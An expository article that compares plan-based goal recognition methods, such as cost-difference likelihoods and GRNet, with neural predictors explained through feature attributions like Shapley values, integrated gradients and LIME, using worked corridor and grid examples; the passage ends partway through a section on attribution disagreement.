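# Are plan-based models easier to interpret than neural predictors with explanations added afterwards?

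## What is being compared, and what counts as interpretable

Goal recognition is the task of inferring what an agent (a person, robot or program) is trying to achieve from the actions it has taken so far. Researchers build systems for this task in two broad ways. A plan-based system holds an explicit model of goals, actions and costs, and uses it to compute which goal would make the observed actions sensible. A learned predictor, usually a neural network, learns the link between behaviour and goals from recorded examples, and explaining its answers requires a second method applied afterwards. Many researchers regard the plan-based system as more interpretable. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "interpretable" and what the explanation is supposed to describe.

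In a hypothetical example, a visitor enters an office building and walks 20 metres down the east corridor. An observer tries to predict whether she is heading for the cafeteria, the lecture hall or the car park behind the building. The table gives invented figures for what two automatic observers might return at that moment.

| Destination | Shortest route from the door | Shortest route that includes the steps taken | Detour | Learned predictor's probability |
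|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cafeteria | 50 m | 50 m | 0 m | 0.71 |
| Lecture hall | 40 m | 58 m | 18 m | 0.08 |
| Car park | 70 m | 76 m | 6 m | 0.21 |

A plan-based system can return the three columns of distances, along with the routes drawn on the floor plan. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022) describes a family of recognisers that compare two such measures for each goal. The closer the two are, the more likely the goal, on the assumption that the agent does not go further than it needs to. The learned predictor returns only the last column. An engineer can then run an explanation method on it and get, for example, a copy of the floor plan with the turn into the east corridor highlighted in red, meaning that this part of the input influenced the prediction most.

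The plan-based system also outputs a probability for each destination. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (2022) uses a formal definition in which a goal recognition problem consists of a planning domain with a starting state, a set of possible goals, a sequence of observed actions and a prior probability for each goal. The solution is a probability distribution over the goals. Both kinds of system therefore give the same form of answer, but they differ in how they produce it.

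### Plans, planners and networks

A *goal* is a condition an agent wants to bring about, such as being in the cafeteria. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one where the goal holds, and a *planner* is a program that searches for such a sequence, usually one with a low total cost. In classical planning, as *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) defines it, yes-or-no facts describe each state, each action's effect is certain, and only the plan's actions change the state. A system's *plan representation* is the explicit data structure of goals, actions, effects and costs from which it computes its output. Older recognisers kept a library of known plans and matched observed actions against it. Many newer ones generate plans as needed, because in most settings nobody can list every plan in advance.

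*Plan recognition* infers the steps as well as the goal. *Inverse planning* infers goals or beliefs by testing which of them would make the observed actions sensible for a planner. An *intention* is a goal together with the plan the agent is committed to carrying out. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) start from the idea of a committed plan, but for their simulated walkers they reduce it to the chosen destination and use "goal" and "intention" interchangeably. This is harmless when only the destination matters, but the distinction would matter if someone wanted to know why two visitors heading for the same cafeteria took different staircases.

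An *alternative action* is something the agent could have done instead, such as turning left at reception. Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, count "Why would you do this rather than that?" among the most common questions that users would ask a planning system. A planner can answer by computing the best plan that contains the alternative and comparing its quality with that of the original plan. The same method works for an agent being observed. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, give their model the initial and final arrangement of some toy blocks and two candidate moves, lifting the red block with one hand or picking up the blue and yellow blocks with both. The model assigns each plan a probability that falls exponentially with the energy the plan requires. It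 finds a plan that starts with the red block and requires especially little energy, because the blocks resting on it then drop into place by themselves.

A *neural network* has no such inventory of moves. It multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function and repeats this layer by layer. Training adjusts the stored numbers until the outputs fit the recorded examples. If the network represents the visitor's intention at all, it does so implicitly in a vector (a list of numbers), and nothing guarantees that any part of the vector corresponds to a particular belief or desire, as Doering and colleagues point out. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of the network's output that a separate method produces afterwards. It may be a sentence, a heat map, a set of similar past cases or a simpler model fitted around the one prediction. A *feature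 attribution* is a post-hoc explanation that scores each input feature's influence on the output.

### Three senses of "interpretable"

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers call their models interpretable without defining the term. He distinguished post-hoc explanation from transparency, which is some understanding of the mechanism itself, and identified three senses of transparency.

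*Simulatability* means that a person, given the input and the model's parameters, could work through every calculation in reasonable time and arrive at the same prediction. *Decomposability* means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree stands for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. *Algorithmic transparency*, as Lipton meant it, means that people understand the learning algorithm. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but he saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

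A hand-written planner has no training phase, so this last sense applies to it only if broadened. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) broadens it to cover the procedure by which a model generates its output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still sorts models by Lipton's three senses, requires that the process from input to output be open to scrutiny. Read broadly, that criterion also includes neural networks, since anyone with the model file can inspect every multiplication. A standard shortest-path search also has a proof that it returns the shortest path on the map, though the proof doesn't establish how the visitor will behave.

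A planner can be decomposable without being simulatable. Suppose the office building has 24 doors, each locked or unlocked, and the visitor has some keys. The doors alone allow 2^24, or 16,777,216, combinations, before counting the visitor's position. Suppose also that a planner has to search a few million of these states to find the fastest route. The planner is decomposable because each item in its model is readable, such as that door 7 is locked, that unlocking a door takes five seconds, or that the cafeteria is behind door 12, but it isn't simulatable because nobody could repeat the search by hand.

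Lipton noted that simulatability may cover two measures, the size of the model and the length of the computation. A decision tree can be enormous while the path through it for any one patient stays short. A planner's description might fit on a page, but writing out its computation would take a vast number of pages. Lipton's conclusion, which applies to planners too, was that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

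How much the failure matters depends on who needs the explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) distinguishes explanations of the planner's search, which help the people who debug it, from explanations in terms of the problem it was given, which are more useful to end users. A user can check many properties of a plan without knowing how the program found it. If the system gives the length of the visitor's route to the lecture hall as 58 metres, anyone can confirm it with a tape measure. Confirming that no shorter route exists is harder. A person might do it by eye in a small building, but with 24 doors and a bunch of keys, the user has to trust the search.

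Decomposability has its own weakness, because parts that look meaningful can be fragile. Lipton warned of this in the weights of linear models. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. A planner's action costs deserve the same suspicion. A rule that treats climbing a flight of stairs as equivalent to walking 15 metres of corridor is easy to understand, but another designer might have chosen 40 metres.

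### Faithful and plausible

A readable explanation can still misdescribe the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces people. An explanation can be either one without the other. In an example from Lipton, one network learns to play a game, and another, trained on human players' explanations, learns to describe the player's situation in words. Its descriptions may sound right because people wrote the originals, even if the first network chose its moves for other reasons.

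Jacovi and Goldberg also use a hypothetical example to show why user studies cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful to a system's computation. A system highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon perform better with the highlights because sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, even though the highlights always misreport the computation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in a courtroom, where a judge might mistake it for the real basis of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

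Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that designers should build inherently interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that inherent interpretability is itself a claim that needs the same verification as any post-hoc method. This applies to plan-based systems more than their advocates tend to allow. Suppose a goal recogniser's prior probabilities strongly favour the cafeteria because most visitors go there, but its display shows only routes and detours. On a day when the detours point slightly towards the car park and the prior outweighs them, the display shows the route to the cafeteria and omits what decided the prediction. The display is then an unfaithful account of the decision, even though every distance on it is correct.

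Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation of a complex model to be completely faithful, and they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a network's "reasoning" directly and the formal tests all rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

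### True of the model, true of the agent

A faithful explanation matches what the program does, but it can still be wrong about the visitor. Suppose she is going to the lecture hall, has never been in the building before, and has followed a sign that sends people the long way round. The recogniser ranks the cafeteria first. Its explanation is that her route involves no detour for the cafeteria and an 18-metre detour for the lecture hall, and that smaller detours rank higher. An auditor who checked the code would find every line of this explanation accurate, so it is *true of the model*. But it is wrong about the visitor, and so not *true of the agent*, because she was not minimising distance on a map she had never seen.

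Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, similarly distinguish two sources of error. Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned, and predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the relationships in the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use real records to show how the two can diverge. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years using age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index. One attribution method gave body mass index a score of zero, which is correct for a model that never used it. Another gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues defend the first method for a loan applicant who wants to know how the bank's model treated her, and the second for a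 biologist who cares about the genes rather than the particular model.

"True of the agent" is a stricter standard than either "predictive accuracy" or "true to the data". If the visitor had gone to the cafeteria only because she was following a colleague, the recogniser would have predicted the right door but been wrong about how she chose it. A high score for predicting destinations is therefore fairly weak evidence about the decision process.

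There is good reason to doubt that real walkers choose the shortest route. *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities* (Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) analysed 552,478 walking paths recorded by a phone app from 14,380 pedestrians in Boston and San Francisco. The paths were consistently longer than the shortest available ones. People also tended to take different routes from A to B than from B to A, which minimising distance alone cannot explain, even with random errors in how people judge distances. A model in which walkers prefer streets that point towards the destination fitted better. It gave the higher likelihood to 68% of paths between points 150 metres apart, but the share fell to 53% at one kilometre. The study covered city streets, not corridors, and the researchers did not know the purpose of each walk. They also did not test how often a recogniser that assumes shortest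 routes would name the wrong destination, and many of the deviations may be too small to cause an error. But the recogniser's explanation that the person is trying to keep the distance down would often be false.

Agreement with human observers is a separate check. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* uses data from 30 people who watched a robot arm reach for one of two objects along straight or curved paths. The decision times of three cost-comparing recognisers accounted for 39% of the variation in people's response times, while those of a recogniser that also drew on a library of known paths accounted for 69%. This is evidence about how people interpret motion, but it doesn't explain why any agent moves as it does.

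### The claim, strong and weak

The strong form of the claim is that plan representations are always more interpretable than learned predictors with explanations added afterwards. Few researchers write "always", but Doering and colleagues come close when they describe inverse planning as interpretable by construction and the interpretability of learned predictors as post hoc. They add that inverse planning depends on hand-written assumptions that rarely hold outside controlled settings. Whether the claim holds depends on which of Lipton's senses of interpretability is meant. It is false for simulatability, which requires that a person can work through the model's whole computation, because a person can do this for a network with a dozen weights but not for a search of several million states. The claim is easier to defend for decomposability, which requires that each part of the model can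 be understood, but its defenders then need evidence that what the system displays is what determined the output.

The weak form holds that plan representations can be used to answer some questions that feature attributions cannot, such as which way the visitor would have gone if she had wanted the lecture hall, or how much further she has walked than that goal required. An attribution distributes credit only among the inputs the network received, which don't include routes nobody took. A defender of neural networks can reply that the network can be run again with the east corridor marked as closed and every other input unchanged. This gives a new probability for each destination, but there is little reason to trust those probabilities if the training data contained no closed corridors, and it still doesn't give a route. The plan-based system returns a route immediately, though the visitor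 may not take it.

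## Inferring goals from plan costs: navigation and block-stacking tests against neural networks

In the office example, an 18-metre detour was evidence against the lecture hall as the goal, but the distance alone did not give a probability. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner (2010) proposed a way to turn such plan costs into a probability for each goal using an ordinary planning program. Other researchers later tested the method against neural networks, which were usually more accurate, for reasons that matter when judging either method's explanations.

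### From costs to probabilities

For each possible goal, a planner finds the lowest-cost plan that contains the observed actions in order, possibly with other actions in between, and the lowest-cost plan that does not. The cost difference, D, is the first plan's cost minus the second's. If D is negative, avoiding the observed sequence would have raised the cost of reaching the goal, so the goal predicts the observations well. If D is positive, the agent could have reached the goal at a lower cost without following that sequence.

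An ordinary planner can't handle observations, so Ramírez and Geffner encode them in the planning problem. They give each observed action an extra effect that turns on a marker if the previous observation's marker is already on. The last marker is then on only if the plan contains the whole observed sequence. For each possible goal, the planner looks for one plan that reaches the goal with the last marker on and another that reaches it with that marker off, so 20 possible goals require solving 40 planning problems.

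The next step assumes that agents are more likely to follow cheap plans than expensive ones. Ramírez and Geffner make the probability of the observations O, given a goal G, proportional to exp(−b × cost with O), and the probability of not seeing them proportional to exp(−b × cost without O). Since the two must add up to one, the likelihood is:

P(O | G) = exp(−bD) / (1 + exp(−bD))

The positive constant b sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to keep its plan costs low. When b is close to zero, every goal gets a likelihood near 0.5 and the observations hardly matter. When b is large, even a small detour nearly rules a goal out. The observer then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each likelihood by the goal's prior probability and rescaling the results to add up to one.

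Suppose the visitor is in an open hall divided into one-metre squares. She can move one square north, south, east or west, and each move costs 1. Goal A is ten squares due north, goal B is ten squares north and five west, and goal C is five squares due east. She has taken two steps north. The three goals have equal priors, and b is 1.

| Goal | Cheapest plan with the two steps | Cheapest plan without them | D | Likelihood | Posterior probability |
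|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | −2 | 0.881 | 0.63 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.36 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.01 |

To reach A without those two steps, she would have to sidestep and come back, which adds two moves. B has many equally short routes, and some begin by going west. On the way to C, she would have to undo both steps.

### Reading the answer off the costs

An observer can see from this calculation that C is rejected because her steps make the trip there four moves longer than necessary. The calculation also gives a plan for each goal, which the system can draw on the floor. The observer can also use it to find an observation that would change the ranking. If she stepped west next, the differences would become 2, 0 and 6, and the probabilities 0.19 for A, 0.80 for B and less than 0.01 for C. A neural network given the same imaginary step would return only the new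 probabilities.

The costs also show a weakness in the model. Suppose she keeps going north and stops on A's square. A's cost difference is still −2, and B's is still 0 because walking ten squares north and then five west is a shortest route to B. The probabilities are now 0.64 for A and 0.36 for B, almost the same as after two steps. Yet only one of the 3,003 shortest routes to B begins with ten steps north, so she would be very unlikely to take it if she were choosing among them at random.

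Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge the approximation behind this result. Their formula uses only the lowest-cost plan of each kind and does not add up the probabilities of different plans for the same goal. They consider this reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and no plans tie for the lowest cost. On grids, however, such ties are common. Saying that B stays at 0.36 because her path lies on a shortest route to B would accurately describe the computation but would not explain the visitor's behavior well.

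The accuracy of the costs depends on the planner. A system with a greedy planner, which stops at the first plan it finds, may present a plan as the cheapest when it is not. Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on a puzzle in which an agent stacks six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With a planner that guarantees the cheapest plan, the true word was always among the top-ranked goals, even when the recogniser received only a tenth of the actions. But at that stage an average of six words tied for first place, and each problem took about 20 minutes. A greedy planner took 53 seconds, but it never ranked the true word first when given a tenth of the actions, and did so in 73% of the problems when given all of them.

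### A shortcut for navigation

The second planning problem, finding the shortest route that avoids the observations, is awkward on a map. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) replaced it with the shortest route to the goal, whether or not it includes the observations. They proved that on a map this gives the same D unless all the shortest routes to a goal pass through the observed positions, as they do for goal A in the example. The simpler formula gives both A and B a difference of 0, so it no longer ranks A ahead.

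Masters and Sardina consider this case minor. It never arose in their randomly generated problems, and they could reproduce it only by building a grid with one goal straight ahead and two off to the sides. The original formula gave the goal straight ahead a probability of 0.342 and the others 0.329 each. With b = 1, the same cost differences would have given 0.47 and 0.27. Their figures correspond to a b of about 0.04, so how confident such a system appears depends heavily on a constant the designer chooses.

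Their second simplification takes the cost of reaching the goal from the agent's present position and subtracts the cost of reaching it from the start. This requires no record of the path, and they proved that it ranks the goals in the same order as their first simplification, though the probabilities can differ. On maps of connected rooms, the original method took between 14 and 35 seconds per problem, and the version that uses only the last position took about three seconds. If the entrances and destinations are known, a program can calculate the ranking for every square in advance and look it up later.

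The proof implies that two visitors who entered by the same door and are now standing on the same square get the same ranking, even if one walked there directly and the other wandered for ten minutes. A display that replays the visitor's whole path as the reason for the ranking would be misleading, because the ranking depends only on where the path starts and ends.

### Five domains, several networks

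Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning*, compared the two approaches directly in five artificial domains. In the navigation domain, an agent walked towards one of five goals on maps from the video game StarCraft, shrunk to 64 by 64 squares. The other tasks were to recognise a hacker's aim from attacks on ten servers, the meal a cook was preparing, the word an agent was spelling with eight lettered blocks, and the destinations of packages in a transport network.

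The navigation tests used three kinds of network trained on one map at a time. The first was a fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the previous one. The second was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence item by item and carries a memory forward. Both received the agent's coordinates. The third was a convolutional network, which passes small filters over an image of the map with the path drawn on it. A fourth network, also convolutional, was trained on all the maps together. The cost-based method used for comparison was Masters and Sardina's last-position method, with b = 1 and equal priors.

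The researchers cut off the paths after 25, 50, 75 and 100% of their length and averaged the accuracy over ten maps. The single-map convolutional network was the most accurate, and the fully connected network also beat the cost-based method. On the early parts of paths, the multi-map network was little better than random guessing among five goals, which would be 20% accurate. It could match a complete path to its goal, but a complete path leaves little to predict. In the other four domains, a small fully connected network trained on 1,000 to 3,000 examples beat Ramírez and Geffner's method almost every time.

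Maynard and colleagues give these rough times for the navigation domain:

| Recogniser | Preparation | Each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 10 s | 10 µs |
| LSTM | 30 s | 4 ms |
| Convolutional network, one map | 10 s | 4 ms |
| Convolutional network, all maps | 20 min | 4 ms |
| Ramírez and Geffner | none | 1 s |
| Masters and Sardina | 7 s | 10 µs |

With its costs calculated in advance, the plan-based method is as fast as the fastest network. In the other domains, where no equivalent table of costs was available, Ramírez and Geffner's method took minutes and sometimes hours, while a network trained in about a minute and answered in about a millisecond. The networks' preparation times do not include the time spent collecting examples, which the cost-based methods do not need.

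Part of the accuracy gap comes from how the researchers scored ties. Ramírez and Geffner counted an answer as correct if the true goal was among those ranked first. Maynard and colleagues considered this artificial and picked one of the tied goals at random. A recogniser that always tied six goals for first place, including the true one, would score 100% by the first measure and about 17% by the second. The second measure is the sensible one for a system that has to act on a single prediction, but it penalises a method that often returns exact ties.

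The way the researchers generated the paths is a more serious problem. They used A*, a standard shortest-path search, and added random errors to its estimates of the remaining distance so that the agent would sometimes stray. They suspect that the search still kept choosing similar routes to a goal when several were equally short. A network could learn, for example, that agents bound for the north-east corner always go up before they go right. A cost-based method can't use this pattern, because going right first would be just as good. The researchers offer a similar explanation for the other four domains.

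Maynard and colleagues argue that this is an advantage of the networks rather than a flaw in the test, because people also tend to take the same road when others are equally good or better. That is plausible for someone who walks through the same building every day, but in this experiment the repeated choices came from a search program, and the training and test paths came from the same source. The cost-based method also had no access to the example paths. A designer could have used them to lower the cost of frequently used squares or to adjust the priors, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the networks' lead would have remained.

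The habit also makes it harder to say which model is true of the agent. If the agent went up first because of how its search program breaks ties, a network that has learned this habit captures something about the agent's choices that a table of distances leaves out. But the network outputs only five probabilities, and an engineer could not tell from them that the prediction rests on a habit. Maynard and colleagues concede that extracting a meaningful explanation from a network remains difficult, and that a symbolic recogniser's representation provides one directly. They object that symbolic recognisers are hard to fit to real environments.

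### One network for a whole domain

Most of the networks in that comparison were each limited to one map or one fixed list of goals. *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRNet to remove this restriction. GRNet receives only the names of the observed actions, without their effects or the initial state. An embedding layer turns each name into a vector, an LSTM processes the vectors in order, and an attention layer combines the results in a weighted average. The network gives a score between 0 and 1 to every fact that could be part of a goal in the domain.

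A second component adds up the scores of the facts in each candidate goal and picks the goal with the highest total. In the paper's example, an agent picks up block C, stacks it on block B and picks up block F. The network gives "C on B" a score of 1.000 and "F on C" a score of 0.017, so the goal made up of these two facts totals 1.017. A rival goal totals 0.003. Because the network scores facts rather than whole goals, the list of candidates can change without retraining.

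Anyone can check this last step by hand, and it reveals a questionable design choice. The system adds the scores without averaging them, so a candidate with many facts can beat one with fewer just because it has more scores to add. It is harder to check how the network arrived at 1.000 and 0.017, and Chiari and colleagues leave the analysis of the attention weights to future work.

Each of the six planning domains had its own network, trained on 55,000 examples and tested on several thousand new problems. The comparison system was a landmark-based recogniser. A landmark is a fact that every plan for a goal must make true at some point, and the recogniser favours goals whose landmarks the agent has already achieved. The table gives the percentage of problems each system solved when given 30% or 70% of the actions.

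| Domain | Landmarks, 30% | GRNet, 30% | Landmarks, 70% | GRNet, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 38.9 | 53.4 | 76.0 | 82.6 |
| Depots | 45.9 | 60.9 | 82.1 | 86.3 |
| Drivers and trucks | 43.9 | 61.4 | 79.7 | 83.9 |
| Package logistics | 50.1 | 65.7 | 82.6 | 87.4 |
| Satellites | 69.0 | 71.9 | 90.3 | 93.7 |
| Air travel | 47.9 | 77.0 | 87.1 | 96.0 |

GRNet scored higher than landmark counting in every cell, although the scoring favoured landmark counting by giving it credit whenever the true goal was among several that it returned. GRNet was also faster, taking 0.06 seconds per problem compared with 1.16. But landmark counting is not the cost comparison described above, so these results do not show that GRNet would outperform Ramírez and Geffner's formula computed with an exact planner.

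The study does test whether GRNet had only learned the habits of one planning program. The training plans all came from one planner, while half of the test plans came from another. With 30% of the actions observed, the change of planner lowered accuracy by 7 points in the domain of drivers and trucks. In the other five domains the difference was at most 2.2 points, and in block stacking GRNet did slightly better on the unfamiliar planner's plans. GRNet had evidently learned more than how one planner chooses between equally good options. However, both planners look for low-cost plans, so the test doesn't show how well GRNet would infer goals from human behavior.

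GRNet's accuracy depends heavily on the amount of training data. In the satellite domain, when it was trained on 11,000 examples, a fifth of the full set, its accuracy fell below 40% at every level of observation, while the landmark-based system scored between 69 and 90% without any training. The examples came from a planner, which needs the kind of explicit action model that GRNet was meant to avoid. GRNet also cannot handle actions or facts that were missing from its training data.

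### Mistakes, habits and missing goals

All the cost-based methods assume that the agent roughly minimises the cost of its plan, though the formula tolerates detours. Ramírez and Geffner introduced it because their earlier method discarded every goal that the agent was not pursuing by a lowest-cost plan. In one of their examples, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid takes an inefficient path to goal E. The earlier method would have rejected all six candidate goals, including E. The new one ranks A, B and C highest at first, then C and D, and finally E after 11 steps.

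The formula tolerates detours, but it does not detect when the agent is confused. After the visitor has taken two steps north and one west, it gives B a probability of 0.80. If she then walks around a loop of 20 squares and returns to the same spot, each cost difference grows by 20, to 22 for A, 20 for B and 26 for C. None of the three goals now explains her behaviour, yet the probability of B rises to 0.88. When all the differences are large, the probabilities depend almost entirely on the gaps between them, so a poor fit shared by every goal cancels out.

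Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, report that leading recognisers produce counter-intuitive results when the agent's behaviour is suboptimal. According to *Expecting the unexpected*, a later account of the work, this happens even when the agent is slightly irrational, although people may notice it only when the irrationality is severe. Masters and Sardina propose estimating how far the agent is likely to depart from the best plan and using that estimate to adjust the recogniser's confidence. For the visitor walking in a loop, this should make the recogniser less certain about every goal, but it would not reveal why she was looping.

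Faulty observations can make a rational agent look irrational. *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents* (2022) describes how a recogniser that matches actions against a hierarchy of known plans can fail in the game Minecraft. In its plan for making bread, the player repeatedly harvests wheat and then gathers it. If the player harvests twice before gathering, the observed actions no longer match the beginning of the plan, and the recogniser does not find the goal. Ramírez and Geffner's method is less strict because it allows for unseen actions between the observed ones, but a sensor that misidentified an action would still distort the costs.

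Habits cause a different kind of error. If the visitor always goes to the lecture hall via the coffee machine, the system treats the extra distance as evidence against the lecture hall every morning. A designer could correct the prediction by artificially lowering the cost of that corridor, but the explanation would then include a cost that looks like a distance and actually represents a habit. Human observers seem to use knowledge of familiar routes. In the robot-arm experiment in *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, observers were quickest to recognise the paths that stayed furthest from the wrong object. That path was the straightest for one of the two objects and the most curved for the other. The researchers conjecture that the participants had learned early in the session which curved paths to expect.

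Neither approach can account for a goal missing from its list, because the probabilities of the listed goals must add up to one. If the visitor is looking for a toilet that nobody included, both systems will divide the probability among the cafeteria, the lecture hall and the car park. With the plan-based system, an observer who sees large cost differences for every goal can infer that something is missing, unless the toilet is on the way to the cafeteria. Once someone notices the omission, the plan-based system needs only a new entry in its list and two more runs of the planner, whereas a network with one output per goal has to be retrained.

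### Agents that plan only part of the way

One reply to these objections is to model the agent's planning as imperfect, instead of treating every departure from the best plan as random noise. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the agent searches for a while, acts on the partial plan it has found, and then searches again. The program keeps a set of hypotheses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. As it observes new actions, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted them and extends the partial plans where necessary. In the paper's experiments, it inferred goals more accurately than methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, including from action sequences in which the agent backtracked or failed.

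Suppose the visitor walks up to a locked door, then turns round and goes to fetch a key. A model that compares her path with the optimal complete plan treats the first walk as wasted effort, and so as evidence against any goal behind that door. But if she plans only a few steps ahead, we would expect her to go straight to the door when she wants to get through it. The explanation can then include her mistake of setting off before she had worked out that she needed the key. She might instead have believed that the door was open, but that explanation also requires a model of her beliefs.

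This extra flexibility makes a wasted step ambiguous. The visitor may not have looked far enough ahead, or she may want something else, and which explanation is more likely depends on how much foresight the designer expects of her. That assumption now has part of the role that b had in the simpler formula. An observer can check the inferred goal by waiting to see which door she goes through, but this won't establish how many steps ahead she was thinking.

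## Explaining a neural predictor after the fact: feature attributions and heat maps

The networks in the navigation tests returned only a probability for each destination. The usual way to explain such an output is a feature attribution, which gives each input a score. If the inputs are pixels, a program can display the scores as colours over the image in a heat map, also called a saliency map. The main methods compute these scores differently, and their results can conflict even for a model that can be written in one line.

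### Scoring three cues

Suppose a predictor scores the cafeteria using three cues: the visitor has turned into the east corridor (cue 1), she has read the menu in the lobby (cue 2), and it is lunchtime (cue 3). The score starts at 0.2. It rises by 0.5 if cue 1, cue 2, or both are present, and by 0.3 if cue 3 is present. Today all three are present, so the score is 1.0.

An obvious way to measure influence is to remove one cue at a time and see how far the score drops. Removing either cue 1 or cue 2 leaves the score at 1.0, because the other is enough to add the 0.5. Removing cue 3 lowers the score to 0.7. The three cues therefore get 0, 0 and 0.3.

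*Shapley values*, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide a total among the players who produced it. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate them with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can form a majority, so each party gets a third of the credit. The calculation adds the players one by one, in every possible order, and averages what each player contributes on joining:

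φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set C that leaves out feature i, and v(C) is the model's output when it has only the features in C. The three cues can join in six orders. Cue 1 adds 0.5 in the three orders where it joins before cue 2 and nothing in the other three, so its average contribution is 0.25, and the same is true of cue 2. Cue 3 always adds 0.30. The values sum to 0.80, the full rise from 0.2 to 1.0. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method based on this idea. The number of subsets grows from eight with three cues to more than a billion with 30, so in practice programs approximate the values.

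A *gradient* heat map scores each input by the slope of the output, meaning how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. This requires cues that can take values between absent (0) and present (1). Suppose the model computes "cue 1 or cue 2" as x + y − xy, where x and y are the values of the two cues. The slope for cue 1 is 0.5 × (1 − y), which is zero when cue 2 is fully present. The gradient scores are 0, 0 and 0.30, the same as the scores from removing one cue.

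*Integrated gradients*, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + a(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ da

With all cues absent as the baseline, the slope for cue 1 falls steadily from 0.5 to 0 along the line, so its average is 0.25. The scores match the Shapley values and sum to the difference between the output and the baseline output. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that this sum is a general property. But the scores depend on how the model treats partly present cues. If it computed "or" as 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)², its outputs would be the same as before whenever each cue was either fully present or absent, but cues 1 and 2 would get 0.17 and 0.33.

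Integrated gradients also requires choosing a baseline. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), how to choose it is an open question, though a black image is the common convention for pictures, and 20 to 300 steps along the line bring the integral within 5% of its true value. The original paper claimed that integrated gradients was the only method that satisfied the paper's axioms. Other researchers found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, supplied sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

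*LIME*, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), treats the model as a sealed box. It generates variations on the input, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model that gives more weight to variations close to the original. It chooses the linear model g that minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty for complexity:

Σ (weight of x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + complexity of g

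The coefficients of g are the scores. Suppose LIME uses all eight combinations of the three cues and no complexity penalty. If the combinations have equal weight, the cues score 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30. If each missing cue multiplies a combination's weight by a quarter, cues 1 and 2 score 0.10 each. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, their scores approach zero.

| Method | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
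| Removing one cue | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| LIME, narrow neighbourhood | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients, no cues as baseline | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

### Disagreement about a model that is fully known

Every row of the table is calculated correctly from the same formula. Removing one cue shows what would happen if only that cue were missing. Shapley values divide the total among the cues by fixed rules, including one that gives equal credit to two cues that contribute equally in every combination.

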